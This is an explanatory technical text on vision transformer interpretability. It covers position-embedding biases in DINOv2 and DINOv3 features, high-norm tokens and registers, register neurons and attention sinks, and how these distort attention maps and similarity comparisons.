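*Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) reports that earlier papers prepared the images for this test in two ways. Some shrank the shorter side to 224 pixels and kept only the central square, while others squashed the whole image into a 224 × 224 square.

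In the 3,000-pixel-wide beach photograph, the crop would keep columns 500 to 2,500. If the dog stretched from column 100 to 700, only a third of its box would be inside the crop. The overlap could then be at most 33%, so even a perfect heatmap would count as a failure. Squashing keeps the whole dog but changes its shape. A dog 600 pixels long and 400 high would shrink to about 45 × 45 pixels, which might be harder for the classifier to recognise.

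Żołna and colleagues reported that the choice between cropping and squashing changed their method's error by 0.6%, which they considered small. But their method's error was 36.1%, compared with 36.7% for the best earlier method that also learned without hand-drawn boxes. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the choice changed the error by as much as the difference between the two methods.

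## Position signals in transformer features

Self-attention ignores the order of its inputs. In a transformer with no position information, shuffling a photograph's patches would reorder the output patch tokens but not change their values. Convolutional networks can infer location from their padding, but transformers usually get an explicit position signal, and traces of it often remain in the final features. Two patches can then have similar features because they came from the same place in their images.

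DINOv2 uses *learned embeddings*, one vector per grid position, which the model adds to the patch tokens before the first layer. Its successor, DINOv3, uses a version of *rotary embeddings*, which act inside every attention layer. The layer splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's position. The rotations affect the attention score between a query at position a and a key at position b only through the difference b − a. *ALiBi* (attention with linear biases) also acts in every layer, lowering the attention score between two patches in proportion to the distance between them.

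### Patterns without a photograph

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, noticed grid-like patterns in the feature maps of several vision transformers and suspected that position embeddings caused them. They gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, much as Alsallakh and colleagues had done with their traffic-light detector, so that every patch had the same content. Without position embeddings, the patch tokens would be identical at every layer, so any variation among them in the output must come from position. The output did vary, and its pattern closely resembled the one in the feature map of a cat photograph.

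Two further tests supported the same conclusion. A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings did not show the pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place in the frame while the scene changed, whereas a pattern caused by the objects would have moved with them.

The zero-input test shows that position embeddings can produce such a pattern, but it doesn't measure how much of the pattern in a photograph's features they cause. The comparisons with the cat and the video frames address this only through visual inspection. The model without position embeddings came from a separate training run and may differ in other ways. Some of the other models ran on larger images than they were trained on, and their interpolated position embeddings (see "Patch size, input resolution and enlarged maps") could have added to the patterns. Yang and colleagues say that the underlying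 cause remains unclear.

Position artifacts can occur in models without high-norm tokens, which are another explanation for odd patches in feature maps (see "High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps"). Earlier work had linked high-norm tokens to large, thoroughly trained models, but Yang and colleagues also found grid patterns in small and medium-sized models that had no extreme norms. Weak patterns remained even in DINOv2 models with registers, the extra tokens meant to prevent high-norm patches.

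### Separating content from position

The team described a transformer's output as a sum of three parts:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(p) + h(x, p)

Here x is the image and p the position embeddings. The term f depends only on content, g only on position, and h on how the two interact.

A single run of the model can't separate these terms, so Yang and colleagues ran it on 768 random crops of each image, resizing them and flipping some. A dog's ear might be on the left of one crop and on the right of another, while the position pattern stays fixed to the patch grid. They fitted one map to locations in the photograph and another to positions in the grid, so that the two together reproduced the features of every crop. Halfway through the fitting, they froze the grid map and began fitting a small network to the remainder as the interaction term.

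They then measured how strongly each part was associated with the patch coordinates, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1:

| Model | Original features | Position part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| DeiT-III (trained on class labels) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The content part need not reach zero, because real content is unevenly placed. For example, skies are usually at the top. The score also uses only the most position-dependent channels, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole feature vector depends on position.

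Removing the pattern improved the features' score on a test that labels each pixel by its nearest neighbours in feature space. The original DINOv2 features scored 65.4%. The content map scored 67.8% when the team fitted it alone, 70.8% when they added the position term, and 70.9% when they also added the interaction term. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from combining many crops, which can help for reasons unrelated to position.

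### DINOv3 matches patches by location

In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) used DINOv3 to find an object in one image after a person had marked a similar object in another. They compared the features of the marked patches with those of every patch in the new image. Similarity was high over the right object, but also at the coordinates the marked object had occupied in the first image, regardless of what was there in the new one. These false matches appeared mostly in plain backgrounds, where there was little content to outweigh the position signal.

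In *Lens*, Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) took 300 pairs of satellite image tiles, with 256 patches per tile, and found each patch's closest match in the other tile. The match had exactly the same grid position 5.2% of the time, compared with 0.39% by chance. The 5.2% figure probably understates the influence of position because it excludes matches at nearby positions.

Cuttano and colleagues correct the features in three steps:

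1. Run an image without meaningful content through the model. This gives a matrix F₀ with one row per patch and one column per feature dimension.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition F₀ = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in feature space, ordered by how much of F₀ they account for. Keep the first s columns as a matrix B.
3. Replace the features F of any real image with F(I − BBᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each feature vector that lies along the directions in B.

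For example, suppose each feature vector has three numbers, which stand for fur, brick and horizontal position. In the contentless image, patches on the left have the vector (0, 0, 3), those in the middle (0, 0, 0) and those on the right (0, 0, −3). The decomposition finds a single direction, (0, 0, 1), so the correction sets the third number to zero. The marked patch is a dog's ear on the left of the first photograph, with the vector (2, 0, 3). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives its similarity to two patches in another photograph:

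| Patch in the other photograph | Vector | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick wall on the left | (0, 1, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Dog's ear on the right | (2, 0, −3) | −5 | 4 |

Before the correction, the ear's best match is a brick wall. Someone who saw only the match might conclude that the model confuses fur with brick.

### Which contentless image?

The choice of image matters in principle because the decomposition does not use the patches' coordinates. Shuffling the rows of F₀ would give the same B. The method removes whatever is prominent in the contentless image's features, whether or not it comes from position.

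INSID3 uses a single image of Gaussian noise and removes 500 directions, nearly half of the 1,024 dimensions in the large DINOv3 model. Each patch contains different noise, so some of the removed directions may encode texture. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues use a constant image instead, so any variation between patches must come from position. They subtract the average feature and then remove 64 of 384 dimensions. This reduced the share of matches at the same grid position from 5.2% to 0.8%.

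In practice, the choice of image seems to matter little. Cuttano and colleagues also computed the directions from sets of five or ten images that included black, white, gradient and noise images. The segmentation score on COCO was 57.7%, compared with 57.6% for one noise image and 54.5% without correction.

They also tested the correction on SPair-71k, a benchmark for matching points on similar objects in different photographs. The table shows the percentage of points that the model placed within a distance T of the right location, before and after the correction. T is relative, and a smaller value is stricter.

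| Model | T = 0.05 | T = 0.10 | T = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 66.8 → 67.1 |

The correction shrinks DINOv2's lead over DINOv3 Base at T = 0.10 from 5.5 points to 0.8, so most of the lead came from position. Without the correction, the lead could suggest that DINOv2's features capture object parts much better.

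Position also takes up some of the most prominent directions in DINOv3's features. When Cuttano and colleagues reduced the features to their 32 main components, the corrected version scored 7.8 points higher on SPair-71k, and the advantage shrank to 2.8 points as they kept more components. In the popular figures that show the first three components as red, green and blue, a smooth change of colour may therefore show only where the patches are.

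The bias matters much less for vectors that summarise a whole image. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues found that the correction changed the median similarity between whole satellite tiles by at most 0.012, because the position component was nearly the same in every tile.

### Smooth gradients and fine grids

DINOv2 gained little from the correction, but its features still contain a lot of position information. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its features. They used 100 electron microscope images of fairly uniform materials, because in ordinary photographs a probe could use real cues such as the sky. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. These are seven of the 11 models they tested:

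| Model | How it learned | Position scheme | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small+ | Images alone | Rotary | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 Small | Images alone | Learned | 0.86 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | Learned | 0.79 |
| SAM | Filling in patches, then outlining objects | Learned | 0.77 |
| DeiT | Class labels | Learned | 0.21 |
| CLIP | Captions | Learned | 0.12 |
| EVA02 | Imitating CLIP's features | Rotary | 0.09 |

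Rotary models rank both first and last, so the position scheme alone doesn't determine the score. The training method seems to matter more, though Pawlowsky and colleagues have no explanation for this.

These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who saw clear artifacts in CLIP, DeiT-III and EVA02 but very few in MAE and the original DINO. The two studies probably detected different patterns. A linear probe can easily detect a signal that changes smoothly from one side of the image to the other, which is hard to notice in a feature map, but it can't readily turn a fine, easily visible grid into coordinates. Consistent with this explanation, Yang and colleagues found that the position patterns in DINO and MAE were mostly smooth.

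A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model's features contain no position information. Each probe was also trained on only about 2.5% of an image's patches. For DINOv2 Small, that is roughly 45 to 80 patches with 384 features each, which is enough to find only a strong and simple signal.

Part of the position signal is the same in every image. A DINOv2 probe trained on one micrograph scored 0.80 on other patches of the same image and 0.59 on a different micrograph. Some individual channels were almost pure ramps, whether the image showed a metal alloy or a satellite view.

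### How the bias changes from layer to layer

In DINOv2, individual channels become less related to position in later layers, although a probe that uses all the channels predicts position about equally well in every layer. In DINOv3, individual channels become more related to position in later layers. Pawlowsky and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models encode position, since DINOv2 adds position embeddings once at the start and DINOv3 applies position-dependent rotations in every layer.

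*AutoRASOR* (Zhang, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in DINOv3. The system chooses where an electron microscope should zoom in, so it needs features that depend on the material and not on its position in the frame. The team averaged similarity maps from 45 micrographs at layers 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12. In later layers, patches near the edge more strongly resembled an edge patch, and patches near the centre more strongly resembled the central patch. The team therefore used layer 5.

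This comparison is less conclusive than the probes, because neighbouring patches in one micrograph can also share real texture or shading. Comparing patches from different micrographs would avoid that problem. Choosing an early layer can also have a drawback, since it may contain less information about complex structures.

Rotary embeddings encode only relative positions, but they can reveal absolute ones because the offsets from a patch to its neighbours depend on where the patch is. A patch at the left edge, for example, has no neighbours on its left. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with learned and rotary embeddings but failed with ALiBi and with no position signal.

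They then replaced the position schemes of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of ALiBi that treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, so that no patch is at an edge. They trained the modified models to reproduce the original features, except for the four most position-dependent channels, which they zeroed. R² fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. Zeroing the four channels in the original DINOv2 had lowered R² only to 0.84, and the denoiser from Yang and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.80. When they repeated the training with a fixed position signal in place of ALiBi, the bias returned, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

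### False clusters and part detectors

Position can also create groups that don't exist in the image. K-means clustering, a common way to explore features, divides patches into a chosen number of groups with similar features. On a micrograph of an alloy with the same structure throughout, DINOv2's clusters grouped the patches by location. A researcher might wrongly report that the alloy has a different structure at its centre. The ALiBi models produced clusters spread evenly across the image.

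Pawlowsky and colleagues chose these examples to show the problem, but on ordinary photographs the models' clusters were similar. They found a related error when they trained a classifier to label battery materials from a few hand-marked pixels. With DINOv2 features, the classifier missed some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image. More labels, placed closer together, could reduce the error.

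A channel that responds to height in the image could also be mistaken for a part detector. Suppose a researcher has 100 photographs of standing animals, and the head is in the top quarter of the frame in 90 of them. A channel active only in the top quarter would be active on the head in those 90 photographs, and its most active patches would include many eyes and ears. The researcher might name it a "head detector", although it would be just as active over empty sky. Moving the animals down the frame would reveal the mistake. The shift should ideally be a whole number of patches, to keep the animals' alignment with the patch grid.

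### When position is useful

Position is often useful information, so removing it can hurt performance. For example, Cuttano and colleagues note that sky is easier to identify if the model can use its usual position at the top of the image. They use corrected features only to compare different images, and keep the original features for grouping patches within an image.

Removing position signals also has a drawback for object detection. Yang and colleagues got no improvement from their denoised features until they added a fixed position signal back. With it, detection scores rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points across six models. Adding the same signal to the original features did not consistently improve scores.

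Medical images often have a fixed layout, which makes position more informative. *DINO-KNN* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2026) labelled each patch of an image by finding similar patches in a few annotated examples. With one example, INSID3's correction raised the average score by 4.0 points on natural images but only 1.2 on medical ones. With five examples, it no longer helped on ultrasound, where the score for heart scans was 50.3% without it and 50.0% with it.

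Alasmawi and colleagues suggest that position helps here because organs appear in similar places in every scan. The 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the variation between different choices of examples, so it shows that the correction didn't help but not that it did harm. A classifier given only the patch coordinates would test their explanation directly by showing how well the labels can be predicted from position alone.

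Removing a model's position scheme can cause other problems. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the original DINOv2 still gave similar features to all parts of the head, while the ALiBi version responded more to local colour and texture. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues report that switching off DINOv3's rotary embeddings degrades its features, so they run the model as trained and correct the output.

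Whether to remove the position signal depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that two patches match because they show the same thing, the patches should still match after the position signal is removed. For a claim about how a model reaches its output, the original features are the right ones to study because the rest of the model receives them. An explanation based on corrected features could hide that a diagnosis depended partly on where a shadow appeared in the scan.

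## High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps

Position signals affect every patch. Many vision transformers also have a few patch tokens that differ sharply from the others, and these can dominate an attention map. The map for a photograph of a dog may be almost black except for a few bright spots in the sky or on a blank wall.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues linked these spots to the *norm*, or length, of the token vectors (the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries). They came across the problem through LOST, which finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. LOST worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2, although DINOv2 did well on other tasks that need detailed features.

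In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had output norms between 0 and 100, while a small, separate group had much higher norms. The team set a cutoff of 150, which 2.37% of tokens exceeded, or about six in a 16 × 16 grid. Many papers call these high-norm tokens "outliers" or "artifacts".

High-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of the model's 40, and they first appeared about a third of the way through training. Only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes the team examined had them. They usually occurred in patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, such as plain background. They were also more common near the edges of the grid, perhaps because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

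The way DINOv2 resized its position embeddings probably caused some of the pattern in where high-norm tokens appear. During training, the original code shrank the grid of embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without the blur that prevents aliasing. In the resulting model, high-norm tokens were most common along vertical stripes. The stripes were absent from the models that Darcet and colleagues trained with the blur.

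### How a few patches can hide the rest

Suppose a model divides a photograph into 256 patches, and five patches of sky receive 60% of the attention that the CLS token gives to patches. Each of the five gets 12%. The other 251 share the remaining 40%, or about 0.16% each, so a bright patch gets about 75 times as much attention as an ordinary one. A linear colour scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) would show them like this:

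| Patch | Share of attention | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five sky patches | 12% | 255 |
| A patch on the dog with three times the ordinary share | 0.48% | 10 |
| An ordinary patch | 0.16% | 3 |

The dog gets three times as much attention as its surroundings, but both look black. A logarithmic scale, or a linear one that clips the highest values, would make the dog visible. Neither would explain why the sky patches receive so much attention, and clipping would also hide how much they receive.

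### What high-norm tokens contain

To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on individual patch tokens from DINOv2:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet class of the whole image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
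| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

High-norm tokens contained less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information.

The advantage of high-norm tokens over ordinary tokens ranges from 3 percentage points on ImageNet to 74 on cars. Ordinary tokens also predict the ImageNet class about two thirds of the time, so they contain much more than local information. "Global information" may also be an incomplete description of what high-norm tokens contain, since a sparse-autoencoder study, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), associates them mainly with background and texture (see "Neurons and learned features that respond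 to artifacts").

### Registers as a remedy

If models need tokens for this processing, they could use ones that don't correspond to any patch. Darcet and colleagues therefore added such tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers start from learned values, take part in attention like any other token, and are dropped at the output. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III with and without four registers. Adding the registers increased computation by less than 2%.

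Adding registers eliminated the high-norm patch tokens in all three models. In DINOv2, the registers had the high norms instead, and a single register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps. A probe on that register identified the type of aircraft 71.1% of the time, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers. The score for ordinary patches barely changed. The register seems to have taken over the role of the high-norm patches.

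The effect on LOST was less uniform. The table shows the percentage of images in which LOST correctly located an object, without and with registers, on three sets of photographs:

| Model | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |

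DINOv2 improved greatly but still did not match the original DINO, which scored 61.9% on VOC 2007. OpenCLIP got slightly worse on all three datasets, although registers had removed its high-norm tokens too. LOST can use a layer's queries, keys or values, and for OpenCLIP the team used the values. The spots were clearly visible in maps made from OpenCLIP's keys and queries but not in those made from its values. Registers therefore had little to repair, which explains the lack of improvement but not the slight drop in scores.

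Registers are now widely used. DINOv3's developers chose them after testing two alternatives, according to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026). However, a cleaner attention map is not necessarily faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens induce a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that large DINOv2 models with registers produce unfaithful maps (see "What attention maps show once registers are added").

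### High-norm tokens in smaller models

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated many of these experiments and extended them to other models. They confirmed that high-norm tokens in the giant DINOv2 model tend to occur in redundant areas, and that its attention maps are much cleaner with registers. They also found high-norm tokens in models with fewer than 300 million parameters, including the small DeiT-III and the base-sized OpenCLIP, but not in the base-sized DINOv2. The base-sized OpenCLIP had at least as many as the "huge" version.

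Model size therefore can't be the only cause. The original paper gave some evidence of this, since it reported high-norm tokens in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. Its finding that only large models have them applies to the DINOv2 family.

*Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker et al., 2025) also found high-norm tokens in the small DeiT-III. Adding registers only partially reduced the problem and improved performance modestly, so the claim that registers remove high-norm tokens entirely may not hold for every small model.

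### A fixed cutoff and a top-2% rule select different tokens

The studies can't be compared directly, because they did not define high-norm tokens in the same way. Darcet and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 150, while Baxevanakis and colleagues took the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. Here is what each rule would select in three hypothetical models:

| Norms of the patch tokens | Cutoff of 150 | Top 2% |
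|---|---|---|
| 97% below 100 and 3% above 200 | The whole high group | Two thirds of the high group |
| All between 40 and 60 | Nothing | Tokens with norms just under 60 |
| Spread from 200 to 1,400 | Every token | The upper end of the range |

The first model resembles the giant DINOv2, where the two rules select nearly the same tokens. The third resembles the small DeiT-III, in which most norms lie between 200 and 900 and a long tail reaches 1,400. Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cutoff has to be chosen again for each model. The percentage rule avoids having to choose a new cutoff, but it always selects some tokens, even in a model with no unusual ones.

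The safest approach is to plot the token norms before choosing a cutoff. If the norms form two separate groups, a cutoff between them has a clear meaning. If they don't, the tokens above any cutoff are the upper end of a continuous range, and calling them a distinct type would be a false finding.

### Which probe results hold in other models

Baxevanakis and colleagues ran the probes on six models. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens and then for the top 2%:

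| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error (lower is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Giant | 45.5%, 7.6% | 337, 926 | 50.0%, 68.3% |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.1%, 19.2% | 383, 522 | 55.6%, 57.0% |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.5%, 7.1% | 801, 1,506 | 69.2%, 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.8%, 8.2% | 573, 984 | 59.2%, 69.5% |
| Swin Small | 19.4%, 13.4% | 3,945, 3,687 | 74.1%, 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8%, 100% | 3,826, 5,132 | 69.3%, 63.5% |

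DINOv2 Small is a useful control because it has no distinct high-norm group. Its top 2% were hardly better at predicting the image's class, so the selection rule alone is unlikely to explain the gains of 10 to 18 points in the other three plain transformers. But its top 2% were clearly worse at predicting position and pixels, so some local information can be lost even without real high-norm tokens.

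The position result does not generalise. In OpenCLIP Base, the top 2% of tokens predicted position slightly better than ordinary tokens, although the paper's text says they did worse. In DeiT-III Medium, the difference was negligible. Ordinary tokens in both models scored below 8%, so there was little position information to lose. This fits the low position scores that Pawlowsky and colleagues found for DeiT and CLIP.

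Swin, a windowed transformer, and PVT, which shrinks its grid of tokens in stages like a convolutional network, behave differently. Neither has a CLS token, so their "attention maps" show how much attention each patch receives on average from all the others. In Swin, the high-norm tokens formed coherent regions instead of isolated spots, and the top 2% reconstructed pixels slightly better than ordinary tokens. In PVT-b2, the top 2% were worse at predicting the image's class but predicted position perfectly.

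Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the perfect score to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information, but there may be a simpler explanation. The last grid has 49 positions, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token were nearly always in the same corner, perhaps because of padding in the convolutions, a probe could score close to 100% by always predicting that position. Counting how often each grid position is selected would test this.

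Any claim that high-norm tokens store global information should specify the model. The evidence supports it for several plain vision transformers, but PVT-b2 shows the opposite pattern, and the advantage in Swin is only 2 points.

### Bright patches with ordinary norms

A patch can be bright in an attention map without having a high norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the large DINOv2 model had bright spots in its attention maps that did not appear in its map of token norms. They call these high-attention tokens. In the giant model, which Darcet and colleagues had studied most closely, the two maps were nearly identical, so it was easy to equate high norm with high attention.

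High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps often coincide. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows examples from a multimodal model's image encoder in which the spikes in CLS attention fall on the high-norm tokens.

Some of the apparent exceptions may depend on where researchers measure the norm. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, observed that the highest norms in the large DINOv2 model drop in the last layer, so they identified high-norm tokens one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms after the last layer. But the last layer computes its attention from the tokens that enter it, so a token with an ordinary norm at the output could still have had a high norm when it received the attention. Comparing the attention map with the norms at the layer's input would test this.

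In the large DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens with unusually long key vectors but unusually short value vectors. A long key can produce a high attention score, but a token with a short value adds little to the result. For example, a patch with 75 times the ordinary attention and a value vector one hundredth of the ordinary length contributes less than an ordinary patch. An attention map shows only the weights, so it would make this patch look the most important. The pattern of key and value lengths was not the same in every model they examined.

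### The neurons that create the spots

Jiang and colleagues looked for the part of the network that produces high-norm tokens. After attention, each transformer layer passes every token separately through a small network called an MLP. The MLP changes a token x as follows:

x → x + Σ aₙwₙ

Here aₙ is the activation of neuron n for that token, and wₙ is the neuron's fixed vector of output weights. A few neurons with large activations and large output weights can greatly increase a token's norm.

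The team ran 1,000 ImageNet images through a base-sized OpenCLIP model and recorded the highest patch norm after each attention step and each MLP. The norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6, and the CLS token began attending much more to single patches immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP had consistently large activations on the patch with the highest norm. They were also active on the other high-norm patches in the image, but almost nowhere else.

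Jiang and colleagues call these *register neurons* and give a simple algorithm for finding them:

1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the patches whose norm exceeds a cutoff (75 for OpenCLIP).
2. For every neuron in the layers before the high norms appear, average its activation over the marked patches in each image, then over all images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. For OpenCLIP, the team kept ten from the layers up to layer 5. Changing these also changes the activations in layer 6.

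The ranking doesn't check whether a neuron is inactive elsewhere, so it could also select a neuron that is highly active on every patch. The evidence that these neurons matter comes from changing them. The large DINOv2 model gave similar results. Its norms rose at layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons stood out.

### Moving the spots

To move the spots, the team copied each register neuron's highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero on all other patches. The rest of the network ran as usual. The chosen patch then had a high norm and received high attention from the CLS token, while the other patches no longer stood out. By choosing several patches, the team could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart.

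Two controls support the result. The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons from the same layers did not move the spots, even when those neurons were given the large activations of the register neurons. This suggests that the output weights matter as well as the size of the activation. Unlike the random neurons, the register neurons had large output weights in a few shared dimensions.

The same procedure can move the spots out of the image. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, and copied the activations there. This *test-time register* requires no training, and the high norm and the attention moved to it. In the large DINOv2 model, a probe on the register identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, the same rate as a probe on the high-norm patches the register replaced. A probe on a patch from the centre of the image scored 73.3%.

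Moving the spots also had nearly the same effect on LOST as training with registers. On VOC 2007, DINOv2's score rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for the version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score barely changed (30.8% to 30.9%), as would be expected from the explanation based on its values.

The spots can also appear in other models that use the same features. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, high-norm patches in the encoder received high attention from the language model when answering questions. Adding a test-time register to the encoder made the language model's attention maps cleaner, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Anyone using the original maps to see what an answer was based on could have been misled by patches that had little effect on it.

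*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* offers another way to add registers to an existing model without training it again from scratch.

### Why deleting the activations hurts

If the spots are artifacts, simply deleting them might seem like the easiest solution. Jiang and colleagues tried this on OpenCLIP and measured its *zero-shot* accuracy on ImageNet, where the model labels an image by choosing the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's:

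| Change to the base-sized OpenCLIP model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero everywhere | 55.6% |
| Their activations moved to an added token | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero, with a fixed key and value added to every attention head | 71.3% |

The last row shows that fixed keys and values restored all of the accuracy lost in the drop of almost 16 points. The team computed them by averaging those of a test-time register over 1,000 images, so they were the same for every image and contained nothing about the one being classified. This rules out most versions of the idea that accuracy fell because the bright patches contained something the model needed to recognise the object.

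Part of the explanation is that attention weights always add up to one, so a head must assign attention to some token even when it has little to contribute for a given image. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero. If u is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, the head's output is about 0.4u. Without that token, the other weights grow to add up to one, and the output becomes u, 2.5 times as large. Later layers then receive much stronger signals than they did in training. If the token's value is not zero, they also lose a contribution that was always present. Moving the activations to a new token avoids both problems, because attention can go to that token instead.

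*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attention sink in trained vision transformers. An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention from many others. In the giant DINOv2 model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them left the other tokens almost unchanged. Sinks in deeper layers mostly had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token.

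The team then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final patch tokens. For sinks with short values, setting the value to zero had little effect, but blocking attention to the sink had a large effect. For the other type, both changes had large effects. For both types, replacing the sink's value with one from a different image had much less effect than replacing it with the value of an ordinary token. The sinks' contribution therefore seems to be largely the same from image to image.

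This makes it less convincing that high-norm tokens serve as a memory. Probes can extract the image's class from them, but OpenCLIP classifies ImageNet photographs equally well when a constant replaces those tokens. Other models or tasks might still use the information. The same caution applies to experiments that delete trained registers. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) argue in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that replacing registers with zeros exaggerates how much a model depends on their contents.

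### What a bright spot can and can't tell a viewer

Jiang and colleagues could make almost any patch the brightest in the map without changing any pixels, so a bright spot alone is not evidence that the model used that patch's content. The attention weights are real, so in the terms used earlier, the spot is a misread pattern, not an idle one.

A bright patch isn't necessarily an artifact. A patch on the dog's face may receive high attention because of what it shows. One way to tell the difference is to move the register neurons' activations to an added token and recompute the map. If the spot disappears and the prediction stays the same, the attention had little to do with the patch's content. If the spot remains, an experimenter can cover that part of the photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

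The location of a spot contains a little information, because in most of the plain transformers tested, high-norm tokens tend to occur where a patch resembles its neighbours. A spot in the sky, for example, suggests that the sky is uniform there. But spots on uniform backgrounds can easily mislead a viewer into concluding that the model recognises objects by their surroundings.

A high-norm token can even mark a place whose content the model has lost. CLIP can mislabel an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. This happened in 50.5% of about 1,000 photographs with such text. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text with a uniform colour (7.6%). In an attention map of the altered model, the words would probably be among the brightest areas, and a viewer would conclude that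 the model was using them.

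## What attention maps show once registers are added

Registers remove the bright background spots from many attention maps, and the remaining highlights often look like an outline of the main object. The outline alone doesn't show that the model based its output on that object. In small models, the last layer does draw mostly on the highlighted patches, but in the largest models those patches can have little effect on the output, even when the outline is clean.

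### The claim that DINO outlines objects

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a way to train vision transformers without labels. A student network receives several crops of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Although this training uses no object outlines, the CLS token's attention in the last layer often covered the main object and stopped near its edges.

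To measure this, the team kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. For a small transformer with 16-pixel patches, the overlap was 45.9% with DINO training, 27.3% with training on class labels, and 22.0% for a random baseline. The example masks came from each model's best attention head, so they don't show what the average over heads looks like.

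*Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule to other models. Masks from three other self-supervised methods, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, were about as good as DINO's. Masks from CLIP and from a transformer trained on labels were much worse in the later layers, but closer in the early and middle ones. However, *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) found similar outlines in a redesigned transformer trained on labels, so self-supervision is not strictly necessary.

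These results establish where the attention falls. Using the map to explain the output requires a further assumption.

### The assumption behind the map

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use the term *patch integration assumption* for the view that the CLS token's output is an average of patch features, weighted by attention. If that were right, the brightest patches in the attention map would contribute most, provided their value vectors had similar lengths.

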